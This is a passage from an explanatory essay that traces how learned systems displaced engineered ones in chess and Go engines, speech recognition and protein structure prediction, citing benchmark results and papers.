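| Add the weights of the pieces on the board | up to 7,680 |
| Update the sums after an ordinary move | 512 |

When a king moves, every input in that king's list changes, so the program has to recalculate that set of sums. Kings seldom move until late in the game, so this happens rarely enough that Nasu could describe every piece by its relation to a king. This also lets training value a pawn differently when it shelters the king than when the king is across the board.

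The later layers cannot use the same shortcut because most of their inputs change at every move, so Nasu made them small. They reduce the 512 sums to 32 numbers, then to another 32, then to a single score, using about 17,500 weights in all. These weights are eight-bit integers, and ordinary processors can multiply 32 pairs of such numbers with one instruction, so about 550 instructions perform all the multiplications in these layers.

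NNUE halved Stockfish's speed, from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021). If the 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute that Thompson and colleagues found applied here, halving the speed would lower Stockfish's rating by about 73 points. Stockfish still gained about 93 points with NNUE, so the better evaluation of positions may have added about 165 points. That estimate is probably too high, because the 242-point figure also reflects better algorithms.

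Stockfish's developers achieved the improvement by training the network to predict the scores that the old engine gave millions of positions after searching each to a moderate depth. *Chess AI* (2021) describes NNUE as a "search depth multiplier", because the network's score for a position approximates what the old evaluation would have found by searching further. According to cp4space, generating the training scores took orders of magnitude more computation than training the network on them.

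This history doesn't fit well with Sutton's explanation of the changeovers. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, one person or a small group could train a strong NNUE network in a few days without a supercomputer. Programmers could probably have afforded that several years earlier. For users with ordinary computers, the delay seems to have been due more to the lack of the network design than to the price of compute. AlphaZero fits Sutton's explanation much better.

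With NNUE, Stockfish kept alpha-beta search, added a small network, and by 2022 was beating Leela by what Klein calls a significant margin. That result also complicates the view of Silver and colleagues, who had questioned whether alpha-beta was superior for chess. AlphaZero had gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish, and they argued that alpha-beta carries the network's worst errors up to the final decision, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages over them.

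### Three years to delete the old evaluation

Motohiro Isozaki, another shogi programmer, predicted in 2019 that NNUE could add around 100 points to Stockfish. The official tests of August 2020 came close, with gains of 93 points in fast games and 89 points in 40,000 games with twice the time per move and eight processor threads, so the advantage did not depend on very short games. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. In a game pair, two engines play the same opening twice and swap colours.

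The developers then stopped improving the hand-written function but kept it in the program. The hybrid used it for lopsided positions, where a rough score is usually good enough and its speed is an advantage. The developers also hoped its code would suggest new inputs for the network or new ideas for the search.

By 2023, Stockfish's developers had removed its hand-written evaluation function, according to the change description reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. The function took up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code and scored only positions that were nearly decided. With the old evaluation alone, Stockfish was by then about 250 Elo points weaker than with the network, which corresponds to an expected score of 19% against the network version. In three tests of 100,000 games each, deleting the function weakened Stockfish by about two points, which the developers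 accepted in order to get rid of the code.

Sources disagree about which release of Stockfish removed its hand-written evaluation. The Chessprogramming wiki credits Stockfish 16, from June 2023, but Stockfish's own announcement credits 16.1, from February 2024. The change description supports the later release, since it says the old code had remained through five releases since NNUE arrived, and the fifth is Stockfish 16 if only whole-numbered versions count. Developers deleted the code from the development version between the two releases, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) lists a clean-up "after removal of classical evaluation" on 13 July 2023.

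Stockfish 16.1 also added a second, smaller network to score easily decided positions, which was the last use of the old hand-written function. The developers who deleted that function had suggested that a faster, less accurate network might replace it. Stockfish 19 dropped the small network because the engine played better without it in positions that the network had evaluated poorly.

### Human concepts return as inputs

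The inputs of the original NNUE describe only where the pieces are, so the network has to learn to recognize threats. In November 2025 Stockfish's developers added inputs that describe threats directly, and these reached ordinary users in Stockfish 18 in 2026. Roughly, each new input represents one piece on a particular square attacking another piece on a particular square.

The work took more than half a year, and the developers exchanged over 11,000 messages about it, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025). The test results work out to gains of about 2 Elo points at the shortest time limit, 4 at a longer one and 7 at the longest. These gains are small compared with NNUE's original gain, but Stockfish 18 as a whole, with its improved search and training, was up to 46 points stronger than version 17. Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns, removed some redundant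 threat inputs, and gained up to another 44 points.

Threats and pawn structure were two of the nine parts of the hand-written function that Lai described in 2015. That function assigned each pattern a fixed bonus or penalty. The new inputs only indicate that a pattern is present, and training determines how much it matters. They are therefore priors rather than a return to engineered evaluation, though they do fit Brooks's expectation that people who remove hand-design in one place will add it in another.

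The scores used to train Stockfish's networks have also come to depend less on human chess knowledge. The first NNUE networks learned from searches that used the hand-written evaluation. Since Stockfish 14 in 2021, the developers have also trained on positions from Leela, which learned by playing against itself. For Stockfish 19, they used a strong Leela network to score all of the hundreds of billions of training positions. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, still uses the search method that AlphaZero seemed to have made obsolete, but it now learns to evaluate positions from a network descended from AlphaZero's design.

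### Go before neural networks

Hand-written Go programs never played nearly as well as hand-written chess programs. In chess, counting pieces gives a rough estimate of who is winning, but in Go all the stones are alike, and players win by controlling more of the board at the end. A group of stones that looks safe may be lost, and checking can require following a fight for dozens of moves. Search is also harder in Go, because the first player has 361 possible moves on a full-sized board, compared with 20 in chess.

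From 2006, Go programmers avoided the evaluation problem with an earlier form of Monte Carlo tree search. The program finished the game many times from the current position, using quick and partly random moves, and counted how often each side won. It then ran more of these playouts for the moves that had done best. This works in Go because a simple procedure can score a finished game, even when nobody can write a good formula for evaluating an unfinished one. Go programs reached the level of strong amateurs but stayed well below professionals. Silver and colleagues note that chess programs using this approach were much weaker than those using alpha-beta search.

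Around the end of 2014, Clark and Storkey, and separately a group led by Maddison, trained neural networks to predict strong Go players' moves. Maddison's network played its top-ranked move without any search, and still won nearly all its games against GNU Go, a traditional hand-written program. A network that could suggest good moves was immediately useful to existing programs, which were wasting most of their playouts (simulated games) on bad ones.

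### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined learned and engineered methods. It used one network, trained on human games, to propose moves and another to predict the winner. It combined the second network's predictions with the results of playouts. *CH-Go* (2023) reports that the move-proposing network took 48 input features derived from the rules of Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

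Nineteen months later, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, used no playouts, and replaced the separate networks with one. Its inputs were the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it was. According to *Truth From Zero?*, it reached a rating more than 1,500 points above the best human players. AlphaZero followed two months later. Its opponent in Go was AlphaGo Zero, while its opponents in chess and shogi still used alpha-beta search with hand-written knowledge. *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses how general this design was, though each game still needed its own trained network.

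KataGo brought back some human design. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it from random play, as DeepMind had done, but gave the network extra information about Go. Half of its 18 inputs for each point on the board describe tactical facts that a program can calculate. These include how many empty points adjoin a group of stones, which areas are safe whatever the opponent does, and which stones the opponent can capture in a *ladder*, a long chase in which every move is forced.

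Wu also trained a version for about two days without these inputs or two small rules about passing. With the same training compute, it was 161 Elo points weaker than the full version, which had reached the weaker version's strength with about two-thirds as much compute. The test was too short to show whether the difference would have disappeared in a longer run. More of KataGo's efficiency came from other changes, several of which would work in any game. With all these changes combined, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

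The extra inputs in KataGo mainly reduced the computation needed for training, which mattered to a project with fewer than 30 graphics processors. They may also have made the program more reliable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) calls KataGo the strongest public Go program of its time and says that its modifications protected it from some known weaknesses of Go networks. The researchers still found ways to beat it.

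### Why Go and chess took different courses

Silver and colleagues suggest that the rules of Go suit AlphaGo's type of network. A pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board, and most of what matters is local. In chess, pawns move in only one direction, and a queen can cross the board in one move. The better fit may have helped learned methods get started in Go, but it cannot explain much of the later difference. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and needed eight to overtake the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol. These opponents were not equally strong, so the times are a poor measure of difficulty, but they are no evidence that chess was hard for the network to learn.

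The strength of the existing methods explains more of the difference between chess and Go. In chess, a learned evaluation had to beat a function that experts had refined for decades, while handling millions of positions a second. Go had no good evaluation function. Its programs already ran a whole playout to judge a single position, so a slow network that judged positions better was an improvement from the start.

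That also explains why events happened in the opposite order in the two games. Go programmers added networks to their existing search, then removed the older parts as the networks improved. In chess, the program with the least hand-written knowledge, AlphaZero, came first. The hybrid that overtook AlphaZero's successors appeared three years later, once Stockfish's developers could use a learned evaluation without giving up most of their program's speed. They kept their fast alpha-beta search because it was too valuable to discard, and in 2026 it still contains many hand-written rules.

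## Why did speech recognition change over in two steps?

For decades, engineers built speech recognisers, which turn recorded speech into text, from several separate parts. Around 2010 they replaced one of those parts with a neural network, much as Stockfish's developers later replaced the evaluation function and kept the search. The first change was easy because the other parts could stay the same. Replacing most of those took roughly another decade, because it meant giving up several parts at once, including some that commercial products relied on.

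### The parts of the older system

The older systems began by turning sound into *acoustic features*. Every 10 milliseconds, the program took about 25 milliseconds of the recording, measured the energy in a set of frequency bands, and compressed the measurements into a dozen or so numbers. People designed these steps to discard whatever they thought was irrelevant to telling sounds apart.

A *hidden Markov model* dealt with differences in speaking speed. It represented each speech sound, or phoneme, as a chain of usually three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. At every 10-millisecond step, the model either stayed in its current state or moved to the next, so a drawn-out "ee" took more steps. Neighbouring sounds affect pronunciation, so the "ee" in "leak" could have different states from the "ee" in "meet", and a large system had thousands of states.

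*Gaussian mixtures* scored how well the features at one moment fitted each state. A mixture is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, and features near the centre of a curve get a high score. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes one system with 40 curves for each of 9,304 states, and about 29 million trained numbers in all.

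A *pronunciation dictionary* listed the phonemes in each word. A *language model* estimated how likely each sequence of words was, often from counts of short word sequences in a large body of text. "Leak" and "leek" have the same phonemes, so only the language model could favour "the pipe has a leak". The program searched for the words W that gave the highest value of

P(sound | W) × P(W)

The language model supplied P(W), and the other parts supplied the probability of the sound given those words.

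Training had set many of the numbers in the older recogniser since the 1970s. The recogniser was therefore already a hybrid of learned and engineered parts, and the changeover was a matter of degree.

| Part | Where its knowledge came from | When a network took over |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic features | Formulas that people designed | Often still in use, in simpler form |
| Hidden Markov model | People designed the states; training set most of the probabilities | Second step |
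| Gaussian mixtures | Training on transcribed speech | First step |
| Pronunciation dictionary | Mostly people, by hand | Second step |
| Language model | Counts of words in text | Second step, though many systems kept a separate one |

The first step replaced a part that was already learned. The hand-written dictionary survived until the second.

The standard measure of accuracy is *word error rate*, the number of words the system replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. If a tenant says "the boiler in flat nine has been leaking since Monday" and the system writes "the boiler in flat line has leaking since the Monday", it has replaced one word, left out one and inserted one, so its error rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. A fall from 10% to 8% is a 20% *relative* improvement. Error rates depend heavily on the recordings, so only results from the same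 test can be safely compared.

### A network replaces the Gaussian mixtures

In the 1990s, researchers had already tried using neural networks in place of Gaussian mixtures. According to *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020), these systems came close to the best results of the time. But the networks had only one layer between input and output, and Hinton and colleagues say the benefits were too small to seriously challenge Gaussian mixtures.

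From 2009, networks with many layers did well on TIMIT, a small test of phoneme recognition. Groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM then tried them on much harder tasks, and Hinton and colleagues collected the results.

| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
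| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (sentences with any error) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0%, with much more data | 12.3% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

On Switchboard, a system with Gaussian mixtures needed 2,000 hours of speech, adaptation to each speaker and several passes over the recording to reach a word error rate of 18.6%. The deep network matched that with 309 hours and one pass. The translation networks described earlier did far worse than the existing system when trained on small datasets. The speech network probably needed so little data because it replaced only one component and kept the rest of the system.

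A second Switchboard test shows that the networks of the 1990s had too few layers. Gaussian mixtures had an error rate of 23.6%, and a network with one hidden layer did worse, at 26.0%. Adding the neighbouring moments of sound to that network's input lowered its error rate to 22.4%, and rearranging about the same number of weights into seven layers lowered it further, to 17.1%.

Hinton and colleagues blame both the hardware and the learning algorithms of the 1990s for the delay. The new algorithm they had in mind was pretraining, which prepares the layers one at a time before the main training. It mattered less than they first thought, improving the Switchboard result by less than one percentage point. Graphics processors made training 10 to 100 times faster. Faster computation therefore explains the timing of the change better in speech recognition than it does for Stockfish's NNUE.

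The neural network fitted easily into existing systems. For each moment of sound, it estimated the probability of every state in the hidden Markov model. Engineers divided each probability by how common that state was, which gave a score that the existing search could use in place of the Gaussian one. They could therefore keep their dictionary, language model and search program. The old system also supplied the training labels by marking which state each moment of the transcribed recordings belonged to, so a better old system gave better labels and a better network. Stockfish's first networks depended on the old evaluation function in much the same way.

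Microsoft's training procedure for voice search worked unchanged on Switchboard, so other groups could follow it. Speed was a possible obstacle because one network took 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech. Storing its weights as eight-bit integers, which NNUE also did later, cut this to 0.21 seconds on an ordinary processor with no loss of accuracy.

Speech researchers use the word *hybrid* specifically for this combination of a neural network and a hidden Markov model. It became the new incumbent.

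### One network from sound to text

Systems that replace the remaining parts with a single network are called *end-to-end*. Training one is harder because a transcript gives the words but not when each sound occurs. Older systems used a hidden Markov model to work out the timing.

*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) traces the first widely used solution, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), to 2006. In CTC, the network outputs either a letter or a blank at each step. A fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. For example, if a dash represents a blank, "l l – e e – e k" becomes "leek", and the blank between the e's keeps them from merging into one. Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark the timing.

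CTC predicts each letter independently of the other letters in its output, which makes spelling difficult. Two later designs also use the text predicted so far. An *attention* model uses the whole recording to predict each piece of text, while a *transducer* uses only the sound up to the current moment.

End-to-end systems were at first much less accurate than hybrid ones. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) reports a 14.1% word error rate on Google voice searches for an attention model with no dictionary or separate language model. Google's best hybrid system had an 8.0% error rate on the same recordings.

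### Why Google and RWTH Aachen got opposite results

In December 2017, Google researchers reported that an improved version of this attention model had overtaken the company's conventional hybrid production system. *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Chiu, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) gives error rates of 5.6% for the new model and 6.7% for the old one, a 16% relative improvement. But in 2019, a group at RWTH Aachen University found that a hybrid system outperformed an attention model on LibriSpeech, a public benchmark of audiobook recordings. *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (Lüscher, Beck and colleagues, 2019) reports a relative advantage of more than 15% on the clearer recordings and 40% on the harder ones.

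| | Chiu and colleagues | Lüscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training speech | 12,500 hours of voice searches | 960 hours of audiobooks |
| End-to-end error | 5.6% | 3.3% on clearer recordings, 10.3% on harder ones |
| Hybrid error | 6.7% | 2.7% on clearer recordings, 5.7% on harder ones |

Google had 13 times as much transcribed speech, and experiments by Lüscher and colleagues suggest that this mattered. They trained simpler versions of both systems on 100 hours of speech and on the full 960. On the harder recordings, the extra data cut the end-to-end system's error from 40.8% to 15.4% and the hybrid's from 18.6% to 10.7%. If both errors kept falling as power laws, they would be equal at about 7,000 hours, well below Google's 12,500. On the clearer recordings, the two simpler systems already had the same error, 4.8%, with 960 hours.

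Two points per curve are a weak basis for extrapolation. The 100-hour set also contained only clearer recordings, and in this comparison the hybrid had a separate language model while the end-to-end system had none. Still, the result fits what Koehn and Knowles found in translation.

The amount of data cannot explain everything, because Google's first version had the same 12,500 hours of speech and still had an error rate of 9.2%, compared with 6.7% for the conventional system. Changes to the network's structure and training reduced its error rate to 5.8%. Among the training changes, the largest gain came from teaching the network to minimise the expected number of wrong words, instead of only predicting the next piece of text. Adding a separate 80-gigabyte language model then reduced the error rate to 5.6%, so even Google's winning system did not combine the whole pipeline in one network.

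Later results on smaller datasets also count against a fixed data threshold. By 2023, according to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, the best end-to-end system trained on only 300 hours of Switchboard had an error rate of 5.4%, compared with 6.6% for the best hybrid. A large improvement came in mid-2019 from SpecAugment, which makes training examples more varied by hiding random strips of time and frequency in the recordings. Lüscher and colleagues had not used any such method in their comparison. By late 2020, end-to-end systems led on LibriSpeech too.

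Better training therefore reduced the amount of transcribed speech that end-to-end systems needed, but they still needed many more passes over it than hybrid systems did. The Aachen group's end-to-end system went through its training data about 27 times, compared with two and a half times for its hybrid system.

The two groups' hybrids also differed. Aachen's processed each recording both forwards and backwards, so it could not start until the speaker had finished. Google's production system had to serve people waiting for an answer and was probably easier to beat. Hybrids were also still improving, although Sutton's explanation suggests they should have stopped by then. Even without its final language-model stage, Aachen's hybrid made 22% fewer errors on the harder recordings than the previous best hybrid.

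### Why products changed later

Google's 2017 model was not ready for public use. Sainath and Wu (2017) acknowledged in a blog post, *Improving End-to-End Models For Speech Recognition*, that it could not process speech in real time and did worse than the production system on live data. It also misspelled rare names, which the hand-designed dictionary normally handled. December 2017 is therefore the crossover date only on Google's own benchmark.

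Four years later, most benchmarks favoured end-to-end systems, but many companies still used hybrids. Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, explains that accuracy was only one of the things they needed:

- **Streaming:** Most commercial systems have to write while the user is still speaking. A standard attention model waits for the whole utterance, so companies generally preferred transducers.
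- **Latency:** Even a transducer tends to delay each word until it has heard enough of what follows to be confident. Researchers had to change the training to make it commit earlier, sometimes at the cost of accuracy.
- **Adaptation:** Engineers could teach a hybrid a new product name by adding it to the dictionary, or prepare it for medical dictation by changing the language model. An end-to-end network has no separate part to edit.

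Li worked at Microsoft and wrote from the industry's point of view, which makes the survey better evidence about products than benchmark scores are.

A single network had the greatest advantages on phones, where memory is limited. In Google's 2017 comparison, the end-to-end model took up 0.4 gigabytes before the final language-model stage, and the conventional one took up 7.2. Google put its first streaming end-to-end system into the Pixel 4 in 2019, though it still needed an extra component that favoured words likely in the user's situation. Prabhavalkar and colleagues say the version in the 2021 Pixel 6 was significantly better than the 80-gigabyte system in the cloud.

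It is harder to say when other companies switched. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) states that most commercial services still used hybrids, but it cites Li's survey for this claim, so it adds no independent evidence. Prabhavalkar and colleagues also noted in 2023, without giving numbers, that commercial use lagged behind research.

### Speech recognition in 2026

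The leading open systems no longer include hybrids. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an ongoing public comparison that covered 86 systems in March 2026. All the open systems whose designs it classifies are end-to-end. Companies do not disclose the designs of most of the closed systems, so some hybrids may still be in use.

Twelve of the open designs produce their text with a large language model already trained on huge amounts of writing. This restores an advantage of the older pipeline, whose language model could learn from text that nobody had read aloud. General-purpose models can also transcribe well. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came second in a 2026 test with a 2.9% error rate, although Google had not trained it specifically for transcription, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*.

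Streaming is no longer a reason to keep a hybrid system. In September 2026, StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR took first place for recorded audio on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, with a 1.7% error rate (24/7 Wall St., *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot*, 2026). Nine days later, a Microsoft system took first place for live speech with a 2.5% error rate, delivering its transcript 0.13 seconds after the speaker stopped (24/7 Wall St., *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot*, 2026).

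Some hand-designed parts remain. Many networks still take as input the energy in frequency bands that people chose, though without the further compression that suited Gaussian mixtures. Transcription services may also run a separate program to detect when someone is speaking. Brown CCV's *Comparing Speech-to-text Models* describes one in Brown University's service.

Unusual words still need human help too. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) announces a model that customers can give a list of up to 10,000 words to favour, such as drug names and part numbers. Engineers once added such words to the pronunciation dictionary, but customers don't have to specify how the words sound.

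## How did protein structure prediction change within two contests?

Protein structure prediction went from one learned component to a single learned system in two years, a change that took about a decade in speech recognition. The best system of 2018 combined a neural network with a conventional optimisation procedure, and its successor in 2020 used one network for nearly the whole task. Both were entered in the same contest, which had already been testing engineered methods for more than twenty years.

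### The contest and its score

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the *sequence*, quickly and cheaply, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence.

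John Moult and others set up the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994, and it has run every two years since. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have just measured or are about to measure. These shapes are not yet public, so competitors cannot tune their methods to them. Groups typically have three weeks to submit their models, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and independent assessors then compare the models with the measured shapes.

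CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and calculates the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, about the size of a small atom.) GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. For example, percentages of 40, 60, 80 and 96 give a score of 69. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* treats 45 as indicating a correct overall shape and 90 as a reasonable ceiling, because two crystals of the same protein may score only about that high when compared with each other.

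Each contest uses new proteins, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* warns that the proteins had been getting larger since 2014, which could hide some of the progress.

### Copying relatives and assembling fragments

Proteins with similar sequences usually have similar shapes. If the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, contains a relative of the new protein, a program can line up the two sequences, copy the relative's shape and model the parts that don't match. The relative is called a *template*, and the method depends on finding a good one.

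For proteins without templates, the usual method was fragment assembly. A program took short stretches of the new chain, found the shapes that similar sequences take in known proteins, and tried those shapes in the chain one at a time. After each substitution it calculated an *energy function*, a formula that might penalise overlapping atoms and reward burying the amino acids that repel water. It generally kept changes that lowered the energy. The fragments came from data, but people had decided how to score the shapes, so the method was still mainly engineered.

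Fragment assembly worked poorly on long chains, which can fold in vastly more ways. According to CASP's history, the first reasonably accurate model without a template came in the fourth contest, in 2000. Progress continued, but mainly on proteins of 120 amino acids or fewer. A group first accurately modeled a much larger protein, with 256 amino acids, in 2014. Template-based prediction had also been improving more slowly. Its accuracy rose more between 2014 and 2016 than in the decade before 2014.

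### From contacts to finished structures

The first big improvement came from using evolutionary data. Suppose the 20th and 85th amino acids in a chain touch. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stay stable only if the other becomes smaller, so the two positions tend to change together across thousands of related sequences. Programs line up these sequences in a *multiple sequence alignment* and look for such pairs. They also have to discard indirect links, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may change together without touching. Statistical models that fitted all the pairs at once were much better at discarding these links than earlier methods.

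Fragment assembly could use the predicted contacts as an extra term in its energy function. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers also began to train deep networks to predict contacts by recognising the patterns they form in real proteins. The best predictor's *precision*, the share of its predicted contacts that were real, rose from 27% to 47%. Twenty-six methods in 2016 beat the best one from 2014.

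| Contest | New method | Precision of best contact predictor | GDT_TS without templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 (CASP11) | Contacts from statistics of related sequences | 27% | – |
| 2016 (CASP12) | Deep networks for contacts | 47% | 52.9 |
| 2018 (CASP13) | Deep networks for distances, including AlphaFold | 70% | 65.7 |
| 2020 (CASP14) | AlphaFold 2, one network trained end to end | No noticeable increase | About 85 |

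The scores for 2016 and 2018 are averages of the best models that any group submitted. The figure for 2020 is the value for hard proteins on a trend line that starts at about 95 for easy ones, so it is only roughly comparable with the earlier scores.

DeepMind entered the contest in 2018 with AlphaFold. For each pair of amino acids, its network predicted the probabilities of different distances between them, which is much more informative than predicting only whether they touch. A separate program turned these predictions into a score and adjusted the chain step by step to improve it. AlphaFold therefore combined learned and engineered parts, but it learned most of what the energy function used to contain. That makes 2018 a reasonable date for the benchmark crossover on proteins without templates. CASP credits the year's gains mainly to networks that predicted distances, and cites work by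 Xu and Wang as well as DeepMind's.

Methods with more hand-designed parts were still competitive that year. C-QUARK, which added predicted contacts to fragment assembly, had the highest average score of any automated server on 64 hard targets, according to *Improving fragment-based ab initio protein structure assembly using low-accuracy contact-map predictions*. C-QUARK's developers made that comparison, and AlphaFold was not among the servers.

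A network that predicts distances first can produce distances that contradict each other. It can predict that amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart, that B and C are 5 apart, and that A and C are 20 apart, which is impossible. The optimisation step then has to find a compromise, and training never teaches the network which errors most distort the final shape. AlphaFold 2 replaced the two steps with a single network that takes the aligned sequences and any templates and produces the positions of the atoms. Training compares the finished structure with the measured one and adjusts all the weights together. DeepMind also built assumptions about geometry into the network's design.

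In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets and above 80 on almost 90% of them. It averaged 92 even on targets with templates, well above what copying the templates could achieve. It had overtaken both older approaches. Laboratories used its models to solve four structures they were still working on, although CASP's later analysis found that other groups' models would also have worked in some cases.

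### Data, compute or one team?

By 2020 the Protein Data Bank had been collecting structures for almost fifty years. Every competitor could use it, so it cannot explain DeepMind's large lead, though it may well explain why the task could be learned at all. The best evidence for this comes from RNA, which also folds into complicated shapes. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) found that learned methods were still no better than traditional ones on RNA in 2024. They think the main reason is probably the shortage of known structures. The databank released just 116 structures containing only RNA that year. The comparison is imperfect, because RNA is also held together differently from protein.

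Contact prediction needs sequences from many relatives of each protein, and sequence databases grew quickly in the 2010s as sequencing got cheaper. Predictions of how several proteins fit together still depend on these databases. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* that accuracy rose with the variety of sequences in the alignment. But the databases were public too, so their growth fits the improvement across dozens of methods in 2016 better than it fits DeepMind's lead four years later.

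The contribution of compute is harder to judge. Thompson and colleagues estimated from five systems that each tenfold increase in compute added 6.7 points. At that rate, the gain between 2016 and 2018 would have taken about 80 times as much compute, and the gain between 2018 and 2020 roughly another 760 times. Compute for leading AI systems was growing about 16-fold every two years, which suggests that ordinary growth in compute was not enough. But a rich newcomer can jump ahead of such a trend, so DeepMind's hardware may still have contributed a lot.

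The remaining explanation is the design of AlphaFold 2 and the team that produced it. On CASP's ranking, which adds up how far each group's models are above the average entry, AlphaFold 2 scored two to three times as high as the next groups, which had the same public data and the same three weeks to make predictions. University groups were also improving quickly, and might have reached similar accuracy some years later without DeepMind. The result partly supports Sutton's explanation. The learned method won, as he would expect, but it needed decades of accumulated measurements, and when it won seems to have depended more on a new design than on the price of compute.

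### Two years later, almost everyone used it

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 and its code in 2021. At the next contest, in 2022, many of the groups that predicted single proteins well had built on it in some way, and groups that did not use it tended to get more variable results. The top groups had already improved on it, doing somewhat better than standard versions of AlphaFold 2.

Predictions of protein *complexes*, in which several chains fit together, changed even faster. In 2020, competitors produced a successful model for 31% of the complexes. DeepMind then trained a network similar to AlphaFold 2 on complexes and released it as AlphaFold-Multimer. In 2022, when most groups used AlphaFold-Multimer, competitors produced a successful model for 37 of the 41 complexes, or 90%. Research groups could now build on DeepMind's network without repeating the work of developing it.

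By 2024, predictions for single proteins had hardly any room left to improve. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found almost no gain over 2022, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3, because most models already agreed with the measurements about as closely as experimental error allows. The remaining weakness was in large proteins. The best model scored below 90 for 21 proteins or parts of proteins, and only three of those came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids. The highest-scoring group was an automated server, although groups that used human judgement had beaten servers for much of CASP's history.

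The leading groups in 2024 gained their advantage mostly by preparing better alignments and by running AlphaFold many times, then choosing among the results. Zhang and colleagues worry that the contest is becoming a competition of scale. Choosing among the results was difficult, and most of the top groups identified the best of their five submitted models for less than 40% of the complexes.

### Where physics and experts still compete

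CASP's organisers have since moved the contest towards problems that AlphaFold does not solve. In their 2026 call for targets, they tell laboratories that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can model it well.

An antibody's binding loops vary so much that they share no long evolutionary history with the molecule they attach to, so the alignment contains little information about how the two fit together. In 2024 the ClusPro team got the best results on antibodies. The team describes its work in *Modeling Protein–Protein and Protein–Ligand Interactions by the ClusPro Team in CASP16* (Ashizawa, Kotelnikov and colleagues, 2025). Its program used *docking*, which treats the molecules as separate pieces, tries billions of ways to fit them together, and scores each with an energy function. It produced acceptable models for five of the eight antibody targets. To make the comparison fairer,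 Zhang and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 a thousand times on each target. Its average score was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the winner.

The winning team combined traditional physics-based methods with learned ones. It appears to have used AlphaFold to produce the separate pieces, and AlphaFold-Multimer to refine the results and choose among them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success came from the traditional part, and eight targets are too few to be sure of a lasting lead.

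Docking also did better on a bacterial toxin made of two identical chains. The best submitted model scored 0.56, while AlphaFold's models scored close to zero. A related pair of chains was already in the databank, but AlphaFold uses only single chains as templates, so it could not copy how the two fitted together. Some competitors may have succeeded by copying this arrangement, which is the oldest method in the field.

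Learned methods have advanced further on the small molecules used as drugs. Traditional methods were still ahead in 2022, but two years later AlphaFold 3 clearly beat AutoDock Vina, a popular docking program, and every competing group, with a typical error of just over 1 ångström. But the drug companies' test sets were fairly easy, because the databank already contained similar molecules attached to the same proteins. A separate study found that accuracy falls sharply on new combinations of molecule and protein.

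RNA remains the clearest exception. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues report in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* that human experts, not automated servers, led all the top groups in 2024. The most successful group combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold 3. Still, almost all the models were poor when there was no known related structure to copy. In one typical case, the best model correctly predicted nearly all the standard pairings between RNA's building blocks but missed all six unusual ones.

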